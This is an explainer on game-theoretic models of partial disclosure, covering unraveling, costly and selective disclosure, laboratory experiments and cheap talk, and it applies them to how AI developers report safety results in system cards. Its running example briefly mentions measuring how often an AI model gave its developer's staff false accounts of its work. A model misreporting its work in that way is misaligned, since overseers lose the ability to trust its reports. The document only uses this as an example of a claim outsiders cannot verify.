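# Partial Disclosure of Multidimensional Evidence: Cheap Talk, Certification and AI Safety Reports

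## What the sender knows, what it can prove and what it can only say

Partial disclosure of multidimensional evidence, a subject in game theory and the economics of information, concerns a party that knows several facts relevant to someone else's decision, can prove some of them, and can only make claims about the others. Economists built the theory around sellers who describe their goods and managers who report to investors. AI developers are in a similar position when they publish safety results for their own products and outsiders have checked only some of those results.

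Suppose a developer has tested a new AI model on three things: how often it refuses to help with cyberattacks, how it scores on a public coding benchmark, and how often it gave the developer's own staff a false account of its work during months of internal use. The developer reports the figures in a system card, a document describing a model's evaluations and safeguards (some companies call it a "model card" or "model report"). A corporate buyer or a regulator reads the card and decides what to do. An outsider with access to the model could rerun the refusal test and the benchmark to check those figures. Nobody outside the company can rerun the months of internal use, so readers have to take the developer's word for the third figure.

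In game theory, the informed party who reports is the sender, and the party who acts on the report is the receiver. Each fact about the sender that matters to the receiver is a dimension, so what the sender knows is a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called the sender's type. The receiver does not know x and starts from a prior, a probability for each value that x could take. The sender picks a message m, and the receiver uses it to update the prior, then takes an action a, such as setting a price, making a purchase or granting a licence. The sender's payoff is u_S(a, x) and the receiver's is u_R(a, x).

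The conflict comes from the payoffs. A regulator wants the action that fits x, while a developer may want the licence whatever x is. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) builds a very general version of the model on the single assumption that the sender's payoff depends on the receiver's final beliefs and not on the truth.

The remaining part is M(x), the set of messages that a sender of type x can send, which determines what the sender can prove. A message that only senders with a refusal rate of 90% can send proves that rate, while a message that every sender can send proves nothing. Hard evidence is information that the sender can withhold but not falsify. Soft information is information that the sender can state but not prove, and a message about it is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of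 Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor. A patient can verify the number of malpractice suits against him, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", mainly because it lacks detail and does not define "best". A developer's claim that its AI model is "safe" has the same defect until the developer names a test.

Either the sender or the receiver can initiate verification. In certification, the sender arranges for a third party to attest to a dimension, free or for a fee, as when a developer hires an auditor for its refusal test. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022), the sender pays a third party to certify its findings, and without the certificate its message is cheap talk. In a check, the receiver chooses which dimension is verified, as when a regulator asks for the logs of internal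 use.

Soft claims can have some influence without any verification if the receiver thinks the sender might be a type that has to tell the truth. The sender's credibility, θ, is the prior probability that it is this type. Partial disclosure means showing hard evidence on some dimensions while staying silent or making only soft claims about others.

### Verifiability comes in degrees

There are many possibilities between complete proof and mere talk. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) sorts them by what M allows each type to send. The sender in that paper reports a probability, but the same rules work for a test score of 1, 2, 3 or 4.

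| Rule | What a sender with a score of 3 can send | What the receiver can be certain of |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | "3" and nothing else | The score is 3 |
| Full verifiability, with silence allowed | "3", or silence | The score, after "3"; nothing, after silence |
| Certifiable thresholds | "At least 1", "at least 2" or "at least 3" | The score is no lower than the claim |
| Coarse grades (1–2 fail, 3–4 pass) | "Pass" | The score is 3 or 4 |
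| Cheap talk | Any number from 1 to 4 | Nothing |

A coarse grade is hard evidence, but it proves only that a score lies within a range. If 3 and 4 get the same grade, a sender with a 4 cannot prove that it did better than a sender with a 3. A certificate that a product "meets the standard" works the same way.

The classic papers use a more permissive rule, under which the sender may assert any set of possibilities that contains the true one, so its statement can be vague but not false. For example, only a sender whose score is 2 or 4 can say "My score is 2 or 4." Titova and Zhang (2025) use the same rule in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. They also point out that being able to prove things does not always benefit the sender. Depending on the case, every equilibrium with verifiable messages may be better for the sender, on average over its possible types, than every equilibrium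 with cheap talk, or every one may be worse.

The rule can differ across dimensions. For the developer above, M(x) requires the message to be true about the benchmark but allows any claim about the months of internal use.

### Equilibrium and the meaning of silence

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) defines equilibrium for a sender whose type is a point in n dimensions. In equilibrium, each type sends the message that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond, and the receiver takes the best action given its beliefs. Those beliefs must be consistent with the evidence, so a receiver who has seen proof that a score is 3 cannot still think it might be 1. Where Bayes' rule applies, the receiver must also use it to update the prior, given what each type would have sent.

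The last condition determines what the receiver infers from silence. Suppose the four scores are equally likely and the receiver expects senders with a 3 or a 4 to show their score and the others to stay silent. A silent sender is then equally likely to have a 1 or a 2, so the expected score is 1.5. If half the senders with a 3 also stay silent, the expected score rises to 4.5/2.5 = 1.8. The correct inference therefore depends on which senders stay silent, but their choice depends on what they expect the receiver to infer. In equilibrium, the receiver's inference matches the group that actually stays silent in response to it.

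Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver believes after a message that nobody sends, so she may believe anything the evidence allows. Gieczewski and Titova trace much of the multiplicity of equilibria in disclosure games to this freedom. In one of their examples, an incumbent politician learns whether conditions favour a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, each with probability one half, and can either prove it or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from the challenger whom conditions favour, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent. If silence does not change her beliefs, she keeps the incumbent, because either challenger would give her only 0.5 on average. But with the same payoffs there is another equilibrium in which she treats silence as near-proof that conditions favour the left, and the incumbent loses whatever he does.

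### The unraveling argument

Unraveling is the argument that every sender reveals its evidence because the receiver assumes the worst if it stays silent. Grossman made this argument in 1981, as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In the earlier example with four equally likely scores, the sender can prove its score or stay silent, and the buyer pays a price equal to the score it expects.

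| Scores that stay silent | What the buyer pays for silence | Who gains by showing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 (and 3) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

If everyone is silent, the buyer pays the average, 2.5, and the sender with a 4 does better by proving its score. The buyer then pays 2 for silence, so the sender with a 3 does better by proving its score too. That leaves 1 and 2, at a price of 1.5, and the sender with a 2 also speaks. Only the sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, so the buyer can infer its score from its silence. The rows are steps in the buyer's reasoning, not events in time. Each step follows because, in any group with different scores, the best member's score is above the average, and the average is what that member is paid if it stays silent.

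Vagueness does not help the sender either. Grossman imagines a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. If the seller says that a box contains at least six, the buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

Milgrom's proof works by adding up the payments. Each sender can prove its score, so in equilibrium the four senders receive at least 1, 2, 3 and 4. A buyer whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule pays the right price on average, so the four payments add up to 10. Each sender therefore receives exactly its score, and none has hidden anything that affects the price.

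### What the argument takes for granted

The receiver has to know that the evidence exists. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the receiver didn't know whether the evidence existed, a developer with a bad result could pass for one that never ran the test.

Showing the evidence has to be free, and Grossman considers only disclosures that cost almost nothing to make or verify. A fee gives some senders a reason to withhold it, though *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that positive costs do not by themselves rule out full disclosure.

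The sender must also want the receiver to hold higher beliefs, whatever the sender's type. This is true of a seller promoting a product, but Ali and colleagues note that it fails for a customer who could prove to a monopolist how much she is willing to pay, because he would then charge her exactly that amount.

Full disclosure also depends on the receiver's reasoning. Grossman's buyers need no past experience with the seller because they infer everything from the seller's motives, but they must follow the chain of inference to its end. A buyer who treats a blank as an average score keeps paying 2.5 for silence, so senders with a 1 or a 2 prefer to stay silent.

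For reports on several tests, the most important premise of the classic models is that only one dimension is at stake, and every sender wants to rank higher on it. Grossman's quality is a vector of characteristics, but he ranks the vectors by what the consumer would pay for them. Milgrom's salesman holds N pieces of data, all of which bear on a single unknown quality.

Gieczewski and Titova show how much changes when there is a second dimension that the sender would rather hide. Their sender is high or low (H or L) on one dimension and A or B on the other, with all four combinations equally likely. Its payoff is √Pr(H) − 8(Pr(A) − ½)², where the probabilities are the receiver's beliefs. The sender therefore gains when the receiver thinks it is H and loses when the receiver learns anything about A or B. If every type reveals everything, the high types get 1 − 2 = −1 and the low types get −2.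 If every type stays silent, each gets √0.5, or about 0.71. High types that prove H and don't disclose the other dimension get 1, provided the receiver still considers A and B equally likely.

Full revelation and full silence are both equilibria here, but each depends on the receiver making such a guess. Gieczewski and Titova rule out any equilibrium that a group of types could upset by announcing a joint deviation that only they are able and willing to join. Only partial disclosure remains, in which the high types prove H and say nothing about A or B, and the low types get 0. The sender's average payoff across types is then 0.5, compared with 0.71 under silence, so a sender that could commit before learning its type would choose silence.

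Dimensions can also interact in the payoff. A payoff is supermodular if a high value on one dimension raises the gain from a high value on another, and submodular if it lowers that gain. For example, suppose two safeguards are each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. A regulator who licenses only products with both has the supermodular payoff x₁x₂, because the first safeguard adds value only if the second is present. A buyer who needs just one has the submodular payoff max(x₁, x₂), because the first adds nothing if the second is already present.

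The unraveling argument also assumes that each sender has a message that sets it apart from every worse sender. If senders can only show a pass or fail grade or stay silent, 3 and 4 both show their pass and get 3.5, everyone else gets 1.5, and the unraveling stops there. Later theorists worked out how much must be provable for the result to hold. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, gave sufficient conditions for complete revelation when senders can make only certain certifiable statements. Mathis, in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, extended such conditions to facts that are only partly provable. For a class of games, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, proved that a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when the available evidence is rich enough,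 and applied their results to persuasion with multidimensional types. Each model of partial disclosure drops one or more of the premises above.

### Withholding, choosing and misstating

People who call a report misleading may mean any of three acts. Grossman's example of a diamond seller illustrates two of them, withholding and misstating. If the seller's stone weighs one ounce, he is withholding when he says nothing, or when he says only that it weighs at least half an ounce, which is true but vague. He is misstating if he says it weighs two ounces.

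Choosing what to show is a separate matter, which arises only when the sender has more evidence than it will present. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favorable ones. In such an equilibrium, a developer that has run ten comparable evaluations but has room for only three accurately reports the best three, and a buyer who understands the situation assumes that each of the other seven came out no better than the worst one reported.

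Misstatement, by contrast, needs soft information. Grossman argues that when verification costs nothing, sellers would guarantee their statements, and buyers would treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. He therefore separates laws against lying from laws that compel disclosure. He assumes that lying is already impossible, and under his premises compelling disclosure adds nothing because sellers disclose anyway.

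## Withholding proof and choosing which proof to show

In the unraveling argument, a sender gains nothing by withholding evidence, because the buyer assumes a silent sender is the worst type. Economists have since found several conditions under which a buyer has no good reason to assume this.

### Silence when proof is costly

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as an auditor's fee or the harm done when competitors read the figures. Suppose the sender's score x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the buyer pays the score she expects, and proving the score costs c. A sender that proves its score ends up with x − c. A silent sender gets the average score of the silent group. If the senders below some threshold k stay silent, that average is k/2, and the sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent:

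k − c = k/2, so k = 2c.

If proof costs 0.1 and nobody shows any, the buyer pays 0.5, so only senders with scores above 0.6 gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, the silent group averages 0.3, so senders above 0.4 disclose too. The threshold then falls to 0.3, then 0.25, and continues toward 0.2 in ever smaller steps. One sender in five therefore stays silent and receives 0.1. A sender with a score of 0.19 is worth more than that, but would keep only 0.09 after paying for proof. If proof costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

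The buyer pays silent senders 0.1, which is what they are worth on average, so she does not overpay. The senders bear the loss. Averaged over all scores, the price is 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses, so senders as a group gain nothing from the 0.08 that the average sender spends on proof (a cost of 0.1, paid by 80% of them). Each sender who discloses pays to avoid a price that reflects worse senders' scores.

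### Silence when the evidence may not exist

In the models of Dye (1985) and of Jung and Kwon (1988), disclosure is free, but the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose the sender has run the test with probability 1/2. A silent sender either has nothing to show, in which case its expected score is 1/2, or is hiding a score below k, in which case its expected score is k/2. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur, the buyer pays

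(½ · ½ + ½k · k/2) / (½ + ½k) = (1 + k²) / (2(1 + k)).

The sender at the threshold is indifferent when this price equals k. That gives k² + 2k − 1 = 0, so k = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

This concealment hurts untested senders. They are worth 0.5 on average but receive 0.41, because the buyer cannot tell them apart from the 29% of silent senders who are hiding a bad result.

If the sender has evidence with probability q, the same steps give k = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − q).

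| Chance that the sender has evidence | Scores it hides | Share of silent senders who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

Concealment declines slowly as the buyer becomes more certain that the developer ran the test. Even if she is 99% sure, a developer with a score in the bottom 9% does better to say nothing.

A wider spread of scores reduces the silence that comes from costs but not the silence that comes from possible ignorance. Suppose scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. With a cost of 0.1, the threshold stays at 0.2, so the silent share falls from 20% to 10%. With possible ignorance, the threshold doubles along with the scores, so the silent share does not change. Paying the auditor's fee would end the silence that comes from costs but would not affect the silence that comes from possible ignorance.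 To address that, the buyer needs a reliable record of which tests the sender ran.

### When only the sender knows its cost

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both stories as special cases of one model, in which the sender privately knows what disclosure would cost it. A fixed cost is the case in which all senders face the same c. Possible ignorance is the case in which the cost is either zero or infinite, since a sender without evidence cannot show it at any price. In every version the price of silence, P, solves one equation:

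P = E[x | x < P + c].

A sender with cost c discloses if its score is at least P + c, so each level of cost has its own threshold.

The cases in between behave differently from either extreme. Suppose scores again run from 0 to 1, and half of all senders can disclose for free while the other half face a cost of 0.2. Solving the equation gives P = 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. Senders with no cost disclose from 0.14 upwards, and those with a cost disclose from 0.34. As a result, 24% stay silent, compared with 20% when everyone faces a cost of 0.1, although the average cost is the same. Bertomeu and colleagues similarly prove that, for normally distributed costs, more uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is large enough. Silence also becomes harder to interpret, because a sender with a score of 0.3 may stay silent while one with a score of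 0.15 discloses.

In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, whether a positive disclosure cost leads to any withholding depends on the gap between the best score in the silent group and the group's average. With uniform scores this gap is k/2, which shrinks toward zero as the group gets smaller, so even a tiny cost eventually exceeds it. But if very bad outcomes are common enough, the gap may never get small. In the paper's example of a Laplace distribution (a symmetric bell shape with fatter tails than the normal), the gap is at least 1 whatever the threshold. With any cost below 1, the best silent sender therefore prefers to disclose, and no equilibrium with partial disclosure exists. This may matter for safety results, where the worst outcome can be far worse than the typical one.

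Full disclosure can also occur if senders can publicly spend money on verification that fails. A sender whose value is below the cost of proof spends exactly its value, and the buyer infers the value from the amount. This leaves the sender with nothing, but paying for real proof would have left it with a loss. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would settle on such a wasteful equilibrium. They add a refinement that lets senders propose a credible interpretation of silence. With this refinement, partial disclosure prevails wherever it is possible.

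They then fit the model to 19,060 firm-years of data on whether managers issued earnings forecasts. Neither a fixed cost nor the possibility that managers are uninformed can explain why so many firms announce bad news, since both imply that nobody discloses a result below the threshold. Random costs can explain it if some are negative, for example because a firm expects a penalty for staying silent. The estimated cost has a mean of 1.77 standard deviations of earnings per share and a standard deviation of 4.04 in the same units, so it would be negative in about a third of cases.

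These numbers are hard to interpret. The "cost" includes everything other than expected earnings that affects a manager's decision to issue a forecast, so a large spread may only mean that expected earnings explain that decision poorly. The estimates also assume that costs are unrelated to earnings. When Bertomeu and colleagues allow the two to be correlated, the data no longer determine a single estimate.

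### When the receiver has few options

A sender may still withhold evidence when proof is free and everyone knows the evidence exists. Grossman's buyer could pay a little more for each extra apple in the box, but a regulator who can only grant or refuse a licence cannot reward a slightly better score. A developer that is sure of its licence therefore gains nothing by proving it did better than necessary.

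Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give an example with a seller whose product quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the seller profits only if the buyer takes the product together with an add-on, which she does if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. If every seller proves its quality, one in four makes the sale. If all sellers with a quality of 1/2 or more instead say only "at least 1/2", their average quality is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle from all of them and the chance of a sale doubles to one in two. A seller with a quality of 0.55 gains a sale it would have lost by proving its quality, while a seller with a quality of 0.95 would have made the sale either way.

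*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* gives two necessary conditions for such an arrangement to be an equilibrium. Every sender must do at least as well as it would by proving its exact type, and the receiver must be willing to take the intended action once she knows which types are in the group. These conditions are also sufficient if each type leads to one definite action.

With three actions, a group can consist of separate intervals of quality. Suppose the buyer will also take the product alone if she expects a quality between 1/2 and 3/4, and that this sale earns the seller half as much as the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, types above 11/16 sell the bundle, as do types between 1/4 and 5/16. Types between 5/16 and 11/16 sell only the product, and those below 1/4 sell nothing. Some low-quality sellers therefore earn more than mediocre ones. The seller's average profit is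 9/16 of what a bundle earns, compared with 3/8 under full disclosure.

A seller's ability to prove its quality limits such schemes. If the product alone earns 0.6 of the bundle's profit, a seller that could commit in advance would put some types above 3/4 into the middle group, which sells only the product. Without commitment, those types would prove their quality and sell the bundle, so the middle group cannot extend past 3/4.

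Full revelation remains an equilibrium in all these games, so the theory predicts a range of outcomes. In the version where only the bundle pays, the silent group also depends on the best sellers staying silent, although they would do just as well by proving their quality. If enough of them did, the average of the rest would fall below 3/4 and the buyer would stop buying from them.

### Room for only some of the evidence

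A sender may also be able to show only some of its results, as in Milgrom's model. Suppose it has two independent scores, each uniform between 0 and 1, and can show one. The buyer pays according to the expected sum of the scores. The sender shows the better score, x, and the buyer infers that the other is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and x, with an average of x/2. Her estimate of the sum is therefore 3x/2, and it would be lower if the sender showed the worse score.

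A buyer who assumes the missing score is average, 1/2, estimates the sum as x + 1/2, which is too high for every x below 1. The better of two scores averages 2/3, so her estimate averages about 1.17, while the true sum averages 1.

The error grows with the number of hidden tests. Among ten independent uniform scores, the top three have expected values of 10/11, 9/11 and 8/11, which average about 0.82, while the expected average of all ten is 0.5. The table shows what different receivers would conclude from a report of those three scores.

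| What the receiver believes | Her estimate of the average over all tests |
|---|---|
| The sender ran three tests | 0.82 |
| The sender ran ten, and the other seven are ordinary | 0.60 |
| The sender ran ten and is showing the best three | 0.50 |
| The sender ran twenty and is showing the best three | 0.43 |

The third receiver reasons that the seven unseen scores all lie below 8/11, so they average about 0.36. Combining them with the three she has seen gives 0.5, which is correct. The report misleads only a receiver who does not know how many tests the sender ran or who ignores how the sender chose among them. These figures assume that the scores are independent. If all ten tests measured the same underlying quality, three high scores would also raise her estimate of the other seven.

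### Whether the sender should be free to choose

A regulator could take the choice away by naming in advance which result the sender must show. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies a sender that can verifiably disclose only part of what it knows, and finds that limiting the sender's discretion makes disclosure more informative in some circumstances.

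With the two uniform scores above, the receiver does better when the sender is free to choose which score to show. If a rule fixes which score is shown, the other could still be anything from 0 to 1, which leaves a variance of 1/12. If the sender shows the better score, the receiver also learns that the other one is lower, and the remaining variance averages 1/24.

With pass/fail tests, the number of tests determines whether the receiver learns more when a rule names the test to show or when the sender chooses it. Suppose a sender passes each of N tests independently with probability 1/2 and can show one result. If a rule names the test, the receiver learns that result, which reduces the variance of the total number of passes by 0.25. If the sender chooses, it shows a pass whenever it has one, so the receiver learns only whether it passed at least one test. This reduces the variance by an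 average of N²/(4(2ᴺ − 1)), which is 0.33 with two tests, 0.27 with four, 0.20 with five and 0.02 with ten. Free choice is better with two to four tests and worse with five or more. With ten tests, an average of 1,023 out of 1,024 senders have a pass to show, so the receiver learns almost nothing from seeing one.

According to *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), each item of evidence in Fishman and Hagerty's model also takes one of two values, and the report has room for only one item. A larger pool of evidence can make the report more informative at first, but under some conditions, as the pool keeps growing, the report eventually conveys no information.

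### When the number of tests is unknown

All these calculations assume that the receiver knows how many results the sender has. Dziuda (2011) studied a sender with an unknown number of arguments. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) lists her model among several in which uncertainty about how much a sender could disclose leads to equilibria with partial or no disclosure.

A developer can prove one score and hide another when the buyer is unsure whether the second exists. Suppose the buyer knows that every developer runs a coding benchmark but thinks only half run a refusal test. If the two scores are independent and she pays their expected sum, the developer proves its benchmark score and hides any refusal score below 0.41. The buyer cannot assume the worst about the missing score, because the developer may never have had one.

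A receiver who does not know the number of tests can still infer something about it from the scores. Suppose she thinks the sender is equally likely to have run three tests or ten, and she sees the three scores from the table. If senders always show their best three, scores that high are about thirteen times as likely to come from ten tests as from three. She should be about 93% sure that the sender ran ten, and put the overall average at about 0.52. But she can only do this if she knows how scores are usually distributed, and without that knowledge she cannot tell whether the developer is excellent or selective.

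### How people choose evidence, and how others read it

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues tested selection in a laboratory with 414 students from Columbia University and New York University. In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability, and the sender saw its colour and N balls drawn from it at random. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% a B, 20% a C and 10% a D, and the yellow urn had the reverse proportions. The sender could show the receiver up to K of the drawn balls. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers did better on average when their guesses were more accurate.

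The six treatments combined a K of 1 or 3 with an N equal to K, 10 or 50. Each student took part in one treatment, knew K and N, and played 30 rounds with changing partners and full feedback after each round. The main analysis uses the last 15 rounds.

How much an A proves depends on N, the number of balls the sender has. If the sender has only one ball, an A makes red 82% likely. If the sender has ten and always shows the best, an A makes red only 60% likely. With fifty, the probability of red falls to 50%, because even fifty balls from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5% of the time.

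Most senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When N equalled K, they could be selective only by withholding balls, and they showed about two-thirds of them. With ten or fifty balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the places, with good letters. If an A counts as 4, a D as 1 and a missing ball as a D, the average ball scored 2.31 when senders had one ball and 3.63 when they could pick one of ten. Random picks would have scored 2.5. Just under a quarter of senders made the most selective choice in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56% did so in at least 80% of those rounds.

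A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", held back from misleading the receiver. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow. They made up 17% of the senders who could show three balls out of fifty and earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the selective majority.

Because of them, the messages were often more informative than the theory predicted. The table gives the correlation between the urn's true colour and three guesses: the guess the theory predicted, the best possible guess given what senders did, and the guess receivers made.

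| Balls shown (at most) and available | Theory | Best possible guess | Actual guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Receivers understood that senders were selecting, but they did not correct for it enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average when the sender had one ball and at 64% when the sender had fifty. Farina and colleagues compared such reactions with the best response to what senders actually did. For messages of the same average grade, a larger pool should have lowered guesses by 26 to 43 percentage points, depending on the treatment, but guesses fell by 17 to 28 points. Receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in three of the four comparisons and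 about four-fifths in the other.

They were also too generous towards senders who showed nothing. When N equalled K, their guesses after an empty message were 10 to 15 points too high. Selected evidence led to errors of similar size, between 5 and 12 points. But selection caused more error overall, because nearly every message in the larger pools was selected, whereas senders with no choice of balls hid only about a third of them. A simple model can account for both errors. In it, a fixed share of receivers take whatever they see at face value and infer nothing from what is missing.

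Everyone in the experiment knew the number of tests, N, so these mistakes come from neglecting selection. Readers of a real report often neglect selection and also don't know how many tests were run, and they rarely get the feedback that the students got after every round. But the students were guessing the colour of an urn for small sums, and a professional with more at stake might reason more carefully.

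Farina and Leccese tested whether a visible gap in a report makes readers more suspicious. Senders held one or two secret numbers from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal each one, and receivers guessed the numbers. With two numbers, a receiver may see one and notice that the other is missing. Senders expected this to arouse suspicion, and they revealed 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, up from 16.5% with a single number. Receivers did not become more sceptical. In both versions they guessed close to 3 for a hidden number, the average of all five, although the disclosure rates imply that hidden numbers averaged about 2.

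These results show limits to what a disclosure mandate can achieve. Requiring senders to fill every available place would have changed little in the larger pools of the urn experiment, where senders already did so. In a simulation of the one-ball treatment, mandatory disclosure raised the correlation between guess and colour from 0.32 to at most 0.34. The rule stops senders from hiding bad balls, but it also stops deception-averse senders from hiding good ones when the urn is yellow.

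In theory, letting senders show more evidence helps receivers whatever the size of the pool. In the experiment, letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation for actual guesses from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders had ten balls, but made no significant difference when they had fifty. Shrinking the pool can hurt receivers. When a sender can show three balls, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.84 if it has ten to choose from, but only 0.69 if it has three. A sender who shows a C or a D from a pool of ten reveals that it had little better to show, while a sender who shows the same letter from a pool of three may just have been unlucky.

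## When unprovable claims about several dimensions are believed

If a sender can make any claim without penalty, a receiver should believe a claim only if senders with different scores would choose to make different claims. With a single score, this requires the sender and receiver to want nearly the same thing. With several scores, a sender can credibly make some comparisons between them even when it always wants the receiver to estimate every score higher.

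### One score and a biased sender

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In the version that most later work uses, the sender knows a score x, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants her action a to equal x and loses (a − x)². The sender wants the action to equal x + b and loses (a − x − b)², where b is the sender's bias. The receiver can't take exact reports at face value, because a sender with a score of 0.5 would then report 0.5 + b.

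A cruder report can work. Suppose the sender says "low" if its score is below a cut c and "high" otherwise. The receiver responds with the average score in each group, c/2 or (1 + c)/2. A sender exactly at the cut must be indifferent, so its preferred action has to lie halfway between the two:

c + b = ½ · (c/2 + (1 + c)/2), so c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender with a score of 0.25 prefers an action of 0.35. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but saying "high" leads to 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is. It therefore truthfully says "low".

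With more than two messages, the same condition holds at each cut, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. A larger bias makes the intervals grow faster, so fewer fit between 0 and 1.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Cuts | Variance left after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
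| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

The lost precision hurts the sender too. The sender's average loss is the remaining variance plus b², so before learning its score it would also choose the most precise equilibrium. There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everything the sender says.

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is one in which the developer's messages convey no information. The same is true if the developer wants the highest possible estimate whatever its true score, since it would always send whichever message produced the highest estimate.

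### Ranking one score above another

*Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) showed that such a sender can still be believed when it compares two scores. Suppose the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the receiver starts with an estimate of 1/2 for each. If she believes the claim "the first is higher", her estimates become 2/3 and 1/3, so one rises by as much as the other falls.

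To see why she can believe it, give the sender the same bias b on both scores. If the sender says "the first is higher" instead of "the second is higher", its payoff changes by

(2/3) · (x₁ − x₂).

This is positive exactly when the first score is higher. The bias cancels because it adds the same amount to the case for either claim, so a sender with a bias of 10 ranks the scores as honestly as one with a bias of 0.1.

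The general result requires the two dimensions to be alike. It also requires that neither side gains less from a higher action on a dimension when the true score on that dimension is higher. A developer that gained most from a high estimate of its weaker safeguard would violate the second condition. It would want to rank that safeguard first, so the receiver couldn't believe its ranking.

Rankings become more informative as the number of scores grows. Ranking two independent uniform scores reduces the variance of each from 0.083 to 0.056. With five scores, the variance falls to 0.028, slightly less than one-dimensional talk leaves at a bias of 0.1, and with ten it falls to 0.015. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a complete ranking reveals nearly everything once there are enough independent scores.

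That result depends heavily on independence. In their example of a stock analyst, each stock's value is the sum of a common market factor and a factor of its own. A ranking of very many stocks reveals each stock's own factor but not the direction of the market. Similarly, if a developer's safety scores all depend on how carefully it trained the model, a ranking can show where the model is relatively strong without showing whether the training was careful. Even with two independent scores, the ranking leaves the chance that both are below 0.5 unchanged at 1/4.

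### When a ranking helps the sender

A credible ranking can still leave the sender worse off. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, consider senders whose payoff depends only on the receiver's estimates. The receiver's estimates before any message are an average of the estimates that the possible messages would produce. A sender gains from talk if it prefers the more extreme estimates that follow a message to this average, as it does when its payoff is convex in the estimates.

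The table applies the claim "the first is higher" to four decisions. In the last two, each of two reviewers looks at one dimension and approves if her estimate exceeds a private standard, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Decision | What the sender wants | Without talk | With a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer takes the better of two products or neither | A sale | 50% | 67% |
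| A buyer pays the expected sum of the scores | A high price | 1 | 1 |
| Either reviewer can grant a licence | A licence | 75% | 78% |
| Both reviewers must approve | A licence | 25% | 22% |

In the first row, the buyer's alternative to buying is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, which only she knows. She learns from the ranking which product to consider and raises her estimate of its value to 2/3. In the second row, only the sum matters, so the ranking has no effect.

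*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* shows all three effects in a single example, an auction of one object with two attributes that bidders weight differently. If the seller reveals which attribute is stronger, bidders who value that attribute bid more and the others bid less. With two bidders, the price equals the lower bid, so the expected price falls from 0.50 to 0.44. With three bidders it stays at 0.50, and with four it rises to 0.53.

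More information can also hurt the receivers if they decide together. The paper's example is a defence lawyer addressing two groups of jurors. One group cares whether the defendant is guilty, and the other whether he deserves punishment. Both groups must vote to convict, so the lawyer gains by conceding one point to win the other. In the uniform case, the chance of conviction falls from 25% to 22%, and each juror's expected payoff falls from 0.063 to 0.056. Each juror benefits from knowing more but loses more from the way the other group votes.

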